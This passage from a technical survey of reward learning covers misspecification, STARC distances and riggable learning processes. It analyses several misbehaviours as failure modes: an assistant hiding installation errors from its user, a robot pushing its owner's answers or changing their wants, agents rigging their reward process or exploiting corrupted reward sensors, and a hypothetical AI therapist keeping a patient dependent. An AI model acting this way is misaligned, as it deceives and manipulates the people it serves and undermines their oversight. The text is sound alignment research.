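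Suppose the doors to A, B and C are all open, and R1 is true. The person takes A 50 per cent of the time, B 20 per cent and C 30 per cent, choosing C more often than B because its door is closest to the lift. With β = 1, the learner infers that A is better than C by 0.51 and that C is better than B by 0.41. It ranks B and C in the wrong order but still chooses A, so it has no regret. But if someone locks the door to A, the learner takes C and loses 1.

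Recovering the whole ranking of policies is more demanding. Skalse and Abate prove that the Boltzmann model then tolerates only a wrong β, and that the maximum causal entropy model tolerates only a wrong α. The optimality model tolerates no misspecification, even if the learner only needs the right optimal policies.

Even confusing the two noisy models can cause a loss. Suppose one road ends at a café worth 1.2, and another leads to a square with two cafés worth 1 each. A maximum causal entropy walker with α = 1 gives extra weight to having a choice, so it takes the road to the square 62 per cent of the time. A learner that assumes the walker is Boltzmann-rational concludes that the square is better and goes there, incurring a regret of 0.2.

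Human biases are often systematic in this way, so more accurate models should help. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) with many models from behavioural psychology. Wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models became more accurate.

### Measuring distance by the effect on policies

To say how wrong a learned reward is, we could treat two reward functions as lists of numbers and compute the ordinary distance between them. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, point out that two rewards can be far apart in this sense and rank all policies the same way, or be very close and rank them in opposite orders. Their alternative, standardised reward comparison, has three steps:

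1. Replace each reward with a fixed representative of all the rewards that differ from it only by shaping and redistribution, such as the smallest one.
2. Divide the representative by its length, so that scale no longer matters.
3. Measure the distance between the two results and halve it, which gives a number from 0 to 1.

For a single choice between A, B and C, the first step subtracts the average, which turns R1 into (1, 0, −1). The second step turns this into (0.71, 0, −0.71). The table compares some learned rewards with R1. Its fourth column shows the largest possible loss, measured by R1, from replacing a policy with another that scores at least as high under the learned reward.

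| Learned reward for A, B, C | Ordinary distance from R1 | STARC distance from R1 | Largest loss from a replacement | Regret of its best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200, 100, 0 | 221 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2, 0, 1 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 (R2) | 3 | 0.87 | 2 | 2 |
| −2, −1, 0 | 4.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The exact opposite of R1 is much closer to R1 in ordinary distance than a harmless rescaling is. In the third row, the largest loss comes from switching from a coin toss between A and B to always choosing C. Both policies have value 1 under the learned reward, but the value under R1 falls from 1.5 to 0.

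Skalse and colleagues prove that, in any given environment, there are positive constants L and U such that for all pairs of rewards

L · d · range ≤ largest loss ≤ U · d · range,

where d is the STARC distance and the range is the difference between the best and worst values under the true reward. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss relative to the range. Any other distance with this property agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

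"STARC: A General Framework For Quantifying Differences Between Reward Functions" tests how well different distances between rewards predict the regret of optimal policies. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states, the correlation with regret was 0.856 for a STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC, an earlier distance that ignores differences due to shaping but not those due to redistribution. Estimating the distance from samples is less reliable. In a simulated robot arm task, the estimate was about 0.9 for two rewards that differed only by shaping, whose true distance is zero, although the estimates still put the test rewards in the expected order.

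The third row also shows that a reward can be far from R1 and still have a best policy with no regret. STARC distances thus correspond to the second standard of value learning, applied to the ranking of policies. A small distance can guarantee that the learner nearly meets the third standard too, but the learner may also nearly meet it when the distance is large.

### Slightly wrong assumptions

Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee similar optimal policies. In their 2023 paper, they had supposed that it would lead to similar policies. If the learner's discount factor differs at all from the person's, no bound below 0.5 holds for the STARC distance between the learned and the true reward, unless actions never affect where the agent goes. The same is true if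 the learner is slightly wrong about the transition probabilities. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the standardised rewards.

A small error about how people discount the future can cause a large loss because, as with changes in the environment, large terms may no longer cancel. The results cover all three standard behavioural models. They matter in practice because researchers' estimates of how people discount vary widely, and there is much evidence that people don't discount exponentially at all.

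But a learner can act well even when the reward it infers is wrong. Suppose a person can have coffee worth 2 now or a meal worth 3 one step later. With a discount factor of 0.6, the meal is worth 1.8 now, so the coffee is better by 0.2. A learner that knows the value of the coffee but assumes a discount factor of 0.9 infers that the meal is worth 2, because 0.9 · 2 = 1.8. If it plans with the same wrong discount factor, the two mistakes cancel and it still chooses the coffee.

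The errors cancel for any Boltzmann-rational person if the learner uses the Boltzmann model and plans under the same mistaken assumptions in the same environment. The action that is best under the learned reward is then always the person's most frequent action, which is also best under the true reward. The mistake matters when something changes. For example, if the meal is ready immediately, it is worth 1 more than the coffee, but the learner values them equally.

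Errors in the observed policy look even worse when measured by STARC distance. Skalse and Abate prove that if the observed policy may contain any error, however small, neither noisy model can guarantee a distance below 1. For example, a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 goes left 50.25 per cent of the time if A is worth 0.01 more than B, and 49.75 per cent if it is worth 0.01 less. A learner could easily confuse the two cases. Their rewards are exact opposites, so the distance between them is 1, even though choosing the wrong door loses only 0.01 of reward.

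This is true more generally. Suppose that β is correct and that the learner's estimate of the log-odds between any two actions is wrong by at most δ. The action it takes in each state is then at most δ/β worse than the best one, and adding up these losses over time gives

regret ≤ δ / (β(1 − γ)).

For β = 1, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.02, the regret is at most 0.2. This is consistent with the theorem, because a STARC distance measures errors relative to the range of possible values, which can be tiny if the person is nearly indifferent. Pragmatic reliability therefore holds despite small errors in the data, as long as the environment stays the same and β is right. If β were actually 0.01, the person who goes left 50.25 per cent of the time would lose 1 by going right.

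### Low error on the data, high regret in use

Engineers often check a learned reward on test data. Skalse and colleagues point out that this check shows only that the reward is accurate for the kind of behaviour in the data, but optimising the reward changes the behaviour. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, listed in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, is subtitled "Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret".

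Suppose 70 per cent of the choices in the data are A, 29.9 per cent are B and 0.1 per cent are C. The learned reward is correct for A and B but gives C a value of 3 instead of 0. Its average error on the data is 0.001 · 3 = 0.003. A learner that maximises this reward always chooses C, so the average error on its own choices is 3 and its regret is 2. More test data from the same source would confirm that the average error is 0.003.

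Low error does guarantee low regret if it is low enough for the coverage of the data. Let ε be the average error, and let D be the share of the data that comes from the rarest combination of state and action. The errors in all the combinations then add up to at most ε/D. The learner's policy and the optimal one can differ by at most 1/(1 − γ) in how much discounted time they spend in any combination, so

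regret ≤ ε / (D(1 − γ)).

The example has only one step, so γ is effectively 0, and D is 0.001. An average error of 0.0001 would limit the regret to 0.1. In an environment with a million combinations, D is at most one in a million, so with γ = 0.9 the same guarantee would require an average error of at most 10⁻⁸.

For any fixed data distribution that covers every state and action, a sufficiently small error in the learned reward guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error above zero, there is a data distribution in which a harmful action is so rare that the learned reward can be badly wrong about it and still stay within that error. We therefore can't infer much about regret from an error rate unless we also know what the data cover.

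A common precaution, especially for language models, is to penalise policies that depart from the one that produced the data. The standard penalty leads to a policy proportional to

(share of the action in the data) · exp(learned reward / λ),

where a larger λ means a stronger penalty. With λ = 0.1, the learner in the example still chooses C about 97 per cent of the time. With λ = 0.5 it chooses C only 1 per cent of the time, and its regret is about 0.07, compared with 0.30 for the policy in the data. Whether a given penalty is strong enough depends on how wrong the reward is about rare actions, which is just what the data do not show.

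### Mistaking means for ends

People often choose something for what it leads to. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may like their taste, or she may dislike it but care about her health. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses this example to introduce a mistake in reward learning that can be disastrous even when it is small.

The model environment has three states. The *common state* has a reward of 0, the *instrumental goal* has a reward of −1, and the *terminal goal* has a large reward M. In the common state, an agent that tries to move on reaches the instrumental goal with a small probability ε at each step. It can then stay there or move on to the terminal goal, from which it always returns to the common state. The person wants the highest average reward per step. The best policy is to keep moving, which gives an average of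 ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε). The worst is to reach the instrumental goal and stay there, which gives an average of −1.

The learned reward mixes the true reward r with the long-run value V of each state:

learned reward = (1 − b) · r + b · V,

where b is the degree of confusion between means and ends. Take M = 100 and ε = 0.01. The best average reward is then 0.97. Being at the instrumental goal instead of the common state is worth about 97, because the terminal goal is only one step away. If b is 0.03, the learned reward at the instrumental goal is about 1.9 higher than in the common state. An agent that stays there collects this amount at every step, while one that keeps moving averages only about 1. So it stays, and its true average reward is −1, the worst possible. In this example, any b above about 0.02 has the same effect. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of confusion,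 however slight, the same thing happens if M is large enough and ε small enough.

Unlike potential shaping, the confused reward can do harm, because the agent receives it again at every step, even when it stays where it is. Shaping also rewards progress towards a goal, but it subtracts the potential when the agent leaves a state, so an agent that stays in place gains nothing on average.

A standard way of learning rewards can cause this confusion. A person watches pairs of short clips and says which clip in each pair is better, and the learner assumes that the answer depends only on the rewards earned within each clip. Marklund and colleagues suppose that the person also considers how promising the final state is. If each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, and the comparisons connect all the states, the learned reward converges to V plus a constant. The confusion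 is then complete, and more data would not reduce it. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

Something similar happened when Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must climb a ladder to reach a key, the agent stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that learns to value a patient's brief abstentions from a compulsion. It might keep inducing them without curing the patient, because a cured patient would no longer need it.

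The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that real learned rewards will rarely be exact mixtures of reward and value. They expect problems when highly rewarding states are hard to revisit but states that only lead to them are easy to occupy. Some related confusions do less damage. For example, Knox and colleagues (2024) noted that if the learned reward is exactly how much worse each action is than the best one, its optimal policies are also optimal under the true reward. However, approximations of this learned reward performed poorly in their experiments.

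### Demonstrators who are still learning

A person may also choose badly because they don't yet know what they like. For example, a film viewer may try several genres before settling on thrillers. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what a value learner can infer from such a person. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the person's total regret over T choices is at most f(T), where f(T)/T tends to zero, so average regret vanishes as T grows.

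For a repeated choice among the same options, the learner can simply copy the person's previous choice. Apart from its first guess, its choices are the same as the person's, one step later, so

total regret ≤ 1 + f(T).

If f(T) = √T, the total after 10,000 choices is at most 101, or about 0.01 per choice. The learner's average regret approaches zero even though the learner has no model of how the person learns. But the learner cannot recover the reward, for the same reason that a learner at the junction cannot rule out R0 when the person always goes left.

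Abdel Sadek and colleagues state a similar bound for environments with many states, in which the learner copies the person's last action in each state and the number of states replaces the 1. The bound cannot hold in every environment, because if the learner's first guess leads to a state it can never leave, its regret keeps growing with T even if the person never made a mistake.

The learner can infer a reward from the frequencies of past choices if the person is Boltzmann-rational with a known β and bases each choice on estimates that approach the true reward. If the sum of the rewards is fixed in advance, the average error of the inferred reward tends to zero as long as the person learns fast enough and keeps taking every option often enough. The loss from acting on the inferred reward is at most twice its largest error, so regret also tends to zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture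 stronger bounds on the difference between the predicted and actual choice probabilities but have not proved them.

### Several imperfect demonstrators

Other demonstrators never become optimal, but each may be good at a different part of the task. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) extends the feasible reward set to this case. Each demonstrator has a declared limit on how much value they lose compared with an optimal policy. The learner keeps every reward under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits.

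Suppose a person at the two-door junction goes left 90 per cent of the time and loses at most 0.1 on average. If the right door were better by h, they would lose 0.9h on average, so h can be at most about 0.11. A learner that goes left therefore has a regret of at most about 0.11, even though the person is not optimal and the learner has no model of their mistakes.

Adding demonstrators can only shrink the set of possible rewards. Kim and colleagues prove that if some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to the truly optimal policy and the demonstrators' declared limits are small, that optimal policy is nearly optimal under every remaining reward. A second theorem requires that, for every seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator is close enough to their limit that they would exceed it under that reward. It does not require any demonstrator to be nearly optimal. A uniform reward always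 remains in the set, so the learner selects a reward under which the demonstrators outperform some poor baseline policy by the most.

One experiment used a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall of the truly optimal policy under the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum entropy method that treated the demonstrators as noisy, it barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550. A uniform reward would make this shortfall zero. The shortfall is different from the learner's regret, which measures the learner's policy under the true reward.

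Kim and colleagues also trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to score solutions to arithmetic problems that required up to five calls to software tools. Each of five demonstrators could use only one of the five tools correctly. The trained model scored a fully correct solution higher than one with at most one wrong call in 70 per cent of cases on average, compared with 32 per cent for the maximum entropy method and 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers did not train a policy on these scores, so the experiment does not show whether the more accurate reward model would produce better answers.

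The method depends on the declared limits, because the learner may exclude the true reward if a limit is too strict and will exclude very little if it is too generous. The learner can't work out the right limits from the demonstrators' behaviour, since how much a person loses depends on the reward it is trying to infer. When the right limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on separate data. This requires another way to tell good performance from bad.

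## Actions that change the evidence about the reward

In the results so far, people's behaviour could be noisy, biased or incomplete, but the learner did not cause these faults. Even a learner that chose its own tasks decided only which question a person faced and could not influence the answer. A learner that works alongside people often can. It can phrase a question to make one answer more likely, hide a failure from the person who judges its work, or persuade someone to want something else. It can then settle permanently on a wrong conjecture about the reward because its own actions changed the evidence.

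Unlike at the two-door junction, informative evidence is available here, but the learner's own actions replace it with uninformative evidence.

### Asking and pushing

Suppose a household robot has time for one task, and its owner is equally likely to want cooking or washing. Cooking is worth 10 if the owner wants it, washing is worth 2 if the owner wants it, and the unwanted task is worth 0. The robot can ask a neutral question, which the owner answers honestly, or it can push so hard for the answer "cooking" that the owner will give it whichever task they want.

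| Plan | Person wants cooking | Person wants washing | True average | Average under the final conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask, then do as the person says | 10 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Push for "cooking", then cook | 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Cook without asking | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

A learner scored by the reward it ends up believing in will push, because it expects a reward of 10. The person gets 5 on average, the same as if the learner had cooked without saying anything. If they wanted washing, the regret is 2 every day, since each new push produces the same answer and confirms the conjecture. Pushing makes the two rewards indistinguishable, although one neutral question would tell them apart. Whether a reward is identifiable therefore depends on the learner's policy as well as on the person and the environment.

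A learner can avoid this mistake if it knows that everyone says "cooking" when pushed. It will then still consider the two rewards equally likely after the push. It expects only 5 from cooking, so it prefers to ask, even if asking reduces its reward by up to 1. The mistake arises when the learner plans its actions using a rule that treats every answer as true.

### Riggable and influenceable learning

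Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give a general account of this problem. A *history* h is a complete record of the agent's actions and observations over a fixed number of steps. An environment μ determines the probability of each observation, and a prior ξ says how likely each environment is. A *learning process* ρ is any rule that assigns probabilities to the candidate rewards after each complete history, written P(R | h, ρ). The value of a policy π is then

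V(π) = Σ P(h | π, ξ) Σ P(R | h, ρ) R(h),

where the first sum runs over histories and the second over rewards. The policy affects this value in two ways. It determines what the agent achieves, and it also affects which reward function the agent will use to judge the result.

A process is *uninfluenceable* if it only reports what the agent has learned about its environment. This means that there is some rule η that assigns probabilities to rewards in each environment, such that for every history

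P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ),

with the sum running over environments. The agent can gather more or less evidence about which environment it is in, but it cannot change the answer that η gives there.

A process is *unriggable* if no policy can shift the learned reward on average. From any point in a history, the expected reward function, Σ P(h | π, ξ) Σ P(R | h, ρ) R, must be the same for every policy π. The household robot's process is *riggable* because pushing always leads to the cooking reward, while asking leads to an even mixture of the two rewards.

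Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. New evidence can raise or lower the agent's belief in μ, but the average of its possible later beliefs equals its present belief, whatever the agent does. If we average the equation for uninfluenceable processes over histories, P(μ | h, ξ) becomes the present probability of μ, so the result does not depend on the policy π.

Whether a rule is riggable can depend on what the agent already knows. In the paper's main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. The banker reward is worth 10 and the doctor reward is worth 1, whichever parent the child asks.

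| What the child knows beforehand | Result of asking the mother | Result of asking the father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, on either career with even odds | Either reward, even odds | Either reward, even odds | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is a separate coin toss | Either reward, even odds | Either reward, even odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker, the father doctor | Banker reward | Doctor reward | Riggable |

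In the last row, the child learns nothing from the conversation. It chooses its reward by choosing whom to ask, so it asks its mother.

In the middle row, the child can't be learning a fact about the parents. After the mother says "banker", the child is certain of the banker reward, though the father might say "banker" or "doctor". If the child were learning a fact about the parents, the banker reward would have to be correct even in an environment where the father would say "doctor". But in that environment, asking the father instead would have made the child equally certain of the doctor reward, and the two rewards can't both be correct.

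An unriggable learning process can still lead an agent to behave badly. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that will play chess as White or Black, depending on a coin toss. Normally it gets a reward of 1 if its own side wins, but before the toss it can swap the rewards so that it gets 1 if its opponent wins. The agent is equally likely to be rewarded for a White win or a Black win whether or not it swaps, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

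There is a partial converse. For every unriggable process, one can construct an uninfluenceable process, possibly with a larger set of environments, that predicts the same observations and has the same average reward function after every history. The two processes therefore lead to the same optimal behaviour. The rewards in the new process can be strange, however. For the parents who toss coins, they are:

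- 1.5 times the banker reward minus 0.5 times the doctor reward, if both parents say "banker"
- the reverse, if both say "doctor"
- half of each reward, if they disagree.

After the mother says "banker", the father is equally likely to say either. The average of the first and third lines is exactly the banker reward, as the original process requires. The theorem guarantees, both here and for the chess player, that the behaviour makes sense under some reward, but this reward need not be one that anyone wants.

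An unriggable process alone meets none of the three standards of value learning. An uninfluenceable process at least gives the learner a fact to discover, so identification in the limit is possible if the learner's actions reveal that fact, but it has to be the right fact. *Reward function learning* points out that finding out what an adult wants and doing the opposite is also uninfluenceable, as is following an infant's random answers.

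### Losing under every candidate reward

A riggable process can make an agent accept a loss that no candidate reward justifies. Suppose the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father will say "doctor", and that asking the mother lowers the return by 1 under either reward.

| Choice | Banker reward | Doctor reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

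Asking the father is better by 1 in both columns, but the child asks its mother because it compares the 9 it would get as a banker with the 1 it would get as a doctor. Its regret is positive whichever reward is true, so even pragmatic reliability fails, although the child knew everything relevant from the start.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unriggable process is never certain to do worse than some other policy under every candidate reward. They also prove that, for any riggable process, one can replace the candidate rewards with others, in a way that preserves mixtures, so that the agent's best policy is certain to do worse than some other policy under all of them.

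*Reward function learning* gives a related example of a household robot that can set its own task with levers. Its best plan is to cook two pizzas and then walk to the lever that makes cooking the correct task, even though the walk only serves to justify the cooking afterwards.

### What the person would have said

We can make any learning process uninfluenceable by having the machine learn what the reward would have been if we had never switched it on. Suppose we tell a machine to maximise the reward that someone will write on a note in an envelope an hour from now. The machine can write the note itself. If we instead tell it to maximise the reward that the person would have written if we had never switched the machine on, forging the note doesn't help, because the forgery is no evidence of what the person would have written.

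In formal terms, the designer chooses a default policy d. The correct reward in each environment is then the one that the original process would have learned under that policy:

P(R | η, μ) = Σ P(h | d, μ) P(R | h, ρ)

The new process is uninfluenceable because the agent's actual policy does not appear on the right-hand side. If the household robot's default is to ask a neutral question, the correct reward is whatever the person would have answered. Pushing no longer looks worth 10, so the robot asks the question instead.

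Armstrong and colleagues tested the remedy in a grid of 12 squares. The agent could collect money, worth 10 under the banker reward, or a stethoscope, worth 1 under the doctor reward. Each turn reduced the total by about 0.1. The agent could first go to either parent and ask which reward was correct. If it asked neither, the original process gave each reward a probability of one half. The default policy was to walk to the mother, so her answer defined the correct reward.

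| What the agent knows | Plan under the original process | Value it expects | True value | True value with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say banker, the father doctor | Visit the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer is a coin toss | Ask the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
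| The parents agree, but not on which career | Ask the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the original agent takes a detour to get information it already has. In the second, it avoids asking a question because it already has the answer and would receive less reward after hearing it.

With this remedy, much of the difficulty lies in choosing the default. If the agent had walked to the father by default, his answer would have been the correct one, and nothing in the mathematics favours either parent. The agent also has to work out what would have happened under a policy it may not be following, and once it has pushed someone, it may never find out. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while the machine is running. Designers who want to avoid rigging must therefore settle a great deal in advance, including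 what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. *Reward function learning* suggests that a small amount of rigging might be acceptable in exchange for feedback from people.

### Places where the reward signal is wrong

An agent can also corrupt its evidence without involving a person. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. In a real case, an agent trained on a boat-racing game earned a high score by circling in a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets, but lost every race.

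Their model adds a *corruption function* C to a Markov decision process. In state s the agent observes C(s, R(s)) instead of the true reward R(s), but its regret still depends on R. If rewards can take any value between 0 and 1 and any corruption is possible, every policy has a worst-case regret of at least half the largest possible regret. Armstrong and Mindermann used this result in their argument about irrational people.

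The proof pairs each possible world with its opposite, in which the true reward of every state is 1 − R(s) and the corruption undoes the change. The agent observes the same thing in both worlds, so it acts in the same way. Over t steps, if its true total is G in the first world, it is t − G in the second. Let M and m be the best and worst totals that any policy can reach in the first world. The best total in the second world is then t − m, and the two regrets add up to

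(M − G) + [(t − m) − (t − G)] = M − m.

Therefore, at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. The robot may suspect that the shower's reward is false, but it could equally suspect the reward it observes for baking cakes.

An agent can have high regret even when few states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues consider environments where the agent can reach every state and stay there, many states have high rewards, and at most two states are corrupt. They compare an agent that maximises the observed reward with one that uses the observations only as evidence about the true reward. Both can have an average regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states that could be corrupt. With 100 such states, the regret is 0.99 out of a possible 1. After visiting every state, the second agent settles on the one that looks best given its prior. But the same observations also fit a world in which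 that state has the lowest reward and another has the highest, and further visits would not reveal the difference.

The agent learns about the shower only when it is in the shower. Suppose there are two states, each worth 0 or 1, and at most one of them gives false reports. The agent observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be (0, 1), or they could be (0, 0) or (1, 1) with one report false. Now suppose that in each state the agent receives reports about both states, and the reports are (0, 1) each time. Any other pair of rewards would require both states to give false reports, so the true rewards must be (0, 1).

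Everitt and colleagues call this *decoupled* feedback and prove a general version. Suppose at most q states are corrupt, and corruption depends on the state the agent is in when it receives a report, not on the state the report describes. If the agent can learn about every state either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states, it can determine the whole true reward function in a finite expected time. In the second case, a majority vote is enough because at most q of the reports can be false, so with one corrupt state, reports from three states suffice. An agent that maximises its expected true reward then has vanishing average regret. Both results also assume that the agent can always get from any state to any other, so no early move cuts it off from the evidence.

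A robot could get evidence about the reward in states other than its current one by asking someone in the kitchen about the shower, or from stories, which describe many situations beyond the listener's own. Watching a person act is less helpful, because their actions mostly reveal the value of states they can reach within a few steps. In one example, a machine always misperceives the person's actions while it is in a certain state, and infers that the person wants to stay there. Although the machine has no incentive to deceive itself and treats the person's actions purely as evidence, it stays in that state forever with the greatest possible regret, because its only evidence about the reward comes from the state in which it misperceives that evidence.

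When decoupled feedback is unavailable, an agent can still limit its regret without identifying the reward. A *quantilising* agent picks at random among all the states whose observed reward exceeds some threshold. If it can stay in any state it chooses, there are enough high-reward states, and a fraction x of the states is corrupt, then a suitable threshold keeps its average regret at or below 1 − (1 − √x)². For one corrupt state in a thousand, the bound is about 0.06. The agent never learns which states are corrupt, but its random choice will probably avoid them. This guarantee is weaker than pragmatic reliability, because the regret is small but does not vanish.

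### Judging from a partial view

Developers train many language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare examples of the model's behaviour and the model learns a reward from their choices. If the people see everything, follow the Boltzmann model and compare complete courses of action, their choices determine the total reward of each one up to a constant. That is enough to determine which policies are optimal, so the learner meets the second and third standards.

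Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens when people see only part of what the machine does in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assume that a person uses each observation to form a belief about what happened, then judges the observation by the average total reward under that belief. A standard learner models the person as having seen everything, so it learns this apparent reward instead of the true one.

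Suppose a software assistant can install a program, and the installation fails half the time. A success is worth 6, a failure with a visible error message is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −6. Not trying is worth 0. The user sees only a log. When the log mentions no installation, the user thinks the assistant is equally likely to have not tried or to have hidden a failure, so the outcome seems worth −3 on average.

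| Policy | True average | Average as it appears to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show any error | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Install and hide any error | 0 | 1.5 |
| Do not install | 0 | −3 |

The learner hides its errors. It would stop only if the user, seeing an empty log, put the probability of a hidden failure above 5/6. Lang and colleagues trained agents on a similar task with a simulated user, and the agents switched from hiding errors to showing them at exactly the point the theory predicted.

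They distinguish two ways such a policy can go wrong. In *deceptive inflation*, the learner increases how much people overestimate its results on average, which makes it look better to them. In *overjustification*, the learner reduces how much people underestimate its results, but makes its actual results worse in the process. For example, a doctoral student overjustifies by spending a whole hour with a supervisor explaining last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

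If the observation depends only on what happened, a policy that is optimal for the apparent reward but not for the true one must do at least one of these things, compared with a policy for which the reverse holds. This follows from a short calculation. For any policy,

apparent value − true value = average overestimate − average underestimate.

The learner's policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the truly optimal policy, so apparent value minus true value is larger for the learner's policy. Its average overestimate must therefore be higher, or its average underestimate lower.

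Knowing exactly what people believe helps, but it may not be enough to identify the reward. Lang and colleagues prove that people's choices then determine the total rewards only up to a constant and an *ambiguity*, the set of changes to the reward whose effects average out to zero under the person's belief, whatever the person sees. In the example, the log of a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error. If the user considers both equally likely, their feedback fits a reward of 6 for either kind of success. It fits equally well a reward of 106 for a success in which the assistant would have hidden an error and −94 for one in which it would not, because these also average 6. A learner that settles on the second reward hides its errors even though it knows exactly what the user believes.

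This resembles the rebuilt junction, where the person's choices revealed only the average of A and B. Unlike potential shaping, this can change which policy is optimal. When it does, the learner cannot meet the second standard and can meet the third only if the common-policy condition holds.

The ambiguity sometimes disappears, as in one example of overjustification where the assistant can produce a long log that the user would prefer not to read. A learner that knows the user's beliefs can then recover the total rewards up to a constant. Small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the result, although the size of the effect depends on the environment. In four simulated comparisons, a standard learner never found the optimal policy, while a learner that accounted for the user's partial view found it three times. Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck,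 because some ambiguity remained.

### Modelling what people believe

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume that people think in terms of *features*, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. This avoids the unrealistic task of specifying a probability for everything that might have happened when a person sees only a log file. The true value of a course of action is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the person cares about it. The person's feedback is the same weighted sum, but over the features they believe they see.

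In an early experiment, people watching a video sometimes thought that a simulated hand was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of it. Suppose a viewer gives a score of 5 both to a real grasp and to a hand hovering in front of the ball. A learner that ignores the viewer's beliefs infers that hovering is worth 5. A learner that knows the viewer believed the hand was grasping the ball both times infers that grasping is worth 5 and that hovering has not been scored. If a second camera let the viewer recognise hovering, the viewer could then score it.

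More generally, no ambiguity remains if the true features of every possible course of action are a weighted sum of the features that people believe they see in various observations. The learner can then work out the value of everything the machine might do, including things that people would misjudge if they saw them. Prior knowledge can also remove the ambiguity. For example, if we already know that people don't care about hovering in itself, the second camera is unnecessary.

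Nobody has a complete list of the features that a person uses. Lang and Forré therefore relax the requirement to any model that can represent every combination of values and feedback compatible with the person's real beliefs. If such a model leaves no ambiguity, it can replace the exact one. They propose building one from the internal representations of large AI models, a preliminary idea that they have not tested.

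### When the wants themselves change

These methods assume that the person has a fixed reward function, which their feedback expresses well or badly. In a discussion below *Reward function learning*, one contributor argues that when a machine asks people about their preferences, it learns what they want, but they also learn more about their own wishes and form new preferences. The contributor doubts that anyone can cleanly separate these effects. A comment on *Uninfluenceable learning agents* suggests that simple wants, like having a nice time, mostly exist before the machine asks, but that preferences about the distant future probably do not exist in enough detail to act on. If so, an uninfluenceable process cannot discover them yet.

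Suppose the push for cooking changes what the person wants, not just what they say. Someone who wanted washing now sincerely wants cooking and is delighted with the meal. The robot has achieved 10 by their new wants but 0 by their old ones, when it could have achieved 2.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models such cases by adding the person's state of mind to the environment. Each state of mind has its own reward function, and the machine's actions can move the person from one to another. If some policy is optimal under every reward function the person could come to have, the machine can follow it. If no such policy exists, Carroll and colleagues call the case *normatively ambiguous*. This is the common-policy condition again, but missing evidence is no longer the obstacle, because the analysis assumes that the machine knows all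 the reward functions and exactly how its actions would change them.

The table compares eight criteria for what the machine should maximise. The last column applies each one to a person who wants washing and would keep wanting it if left alone. The robot can wash at once, or push first and then cook.

| Criterion | Which wants count | What it favours here |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | At each moment, the wants the person has then | Push and cook |
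| Final reward | The wants the person ends up with | Push and cook |
| Initial reward | The wants the person starts with | Wash |
| Natural shifts | The wants the person would have had without the machine | Wash |
| Constrained real-time | Current wants, but the machine may not alter how they develop | Wash |
| Myopic reward | Current wants, looking one step ahead | Wash |
| Privileged reward | One set of wants that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer |
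| ParetoUD | All possible wants, none of which may fare worse than if the machine did nothing | Allows either |

ParetoUD, short for Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability, also rules out a policy if another acceptable one is at least as good under every reward and better under at least one. It allows the push because cooking is worth 10 under the new wants and 0 under the old ones, so it is no worse than doing nothing under either. ParetoUD protects the person from harm, but they can still miss out on the washing.

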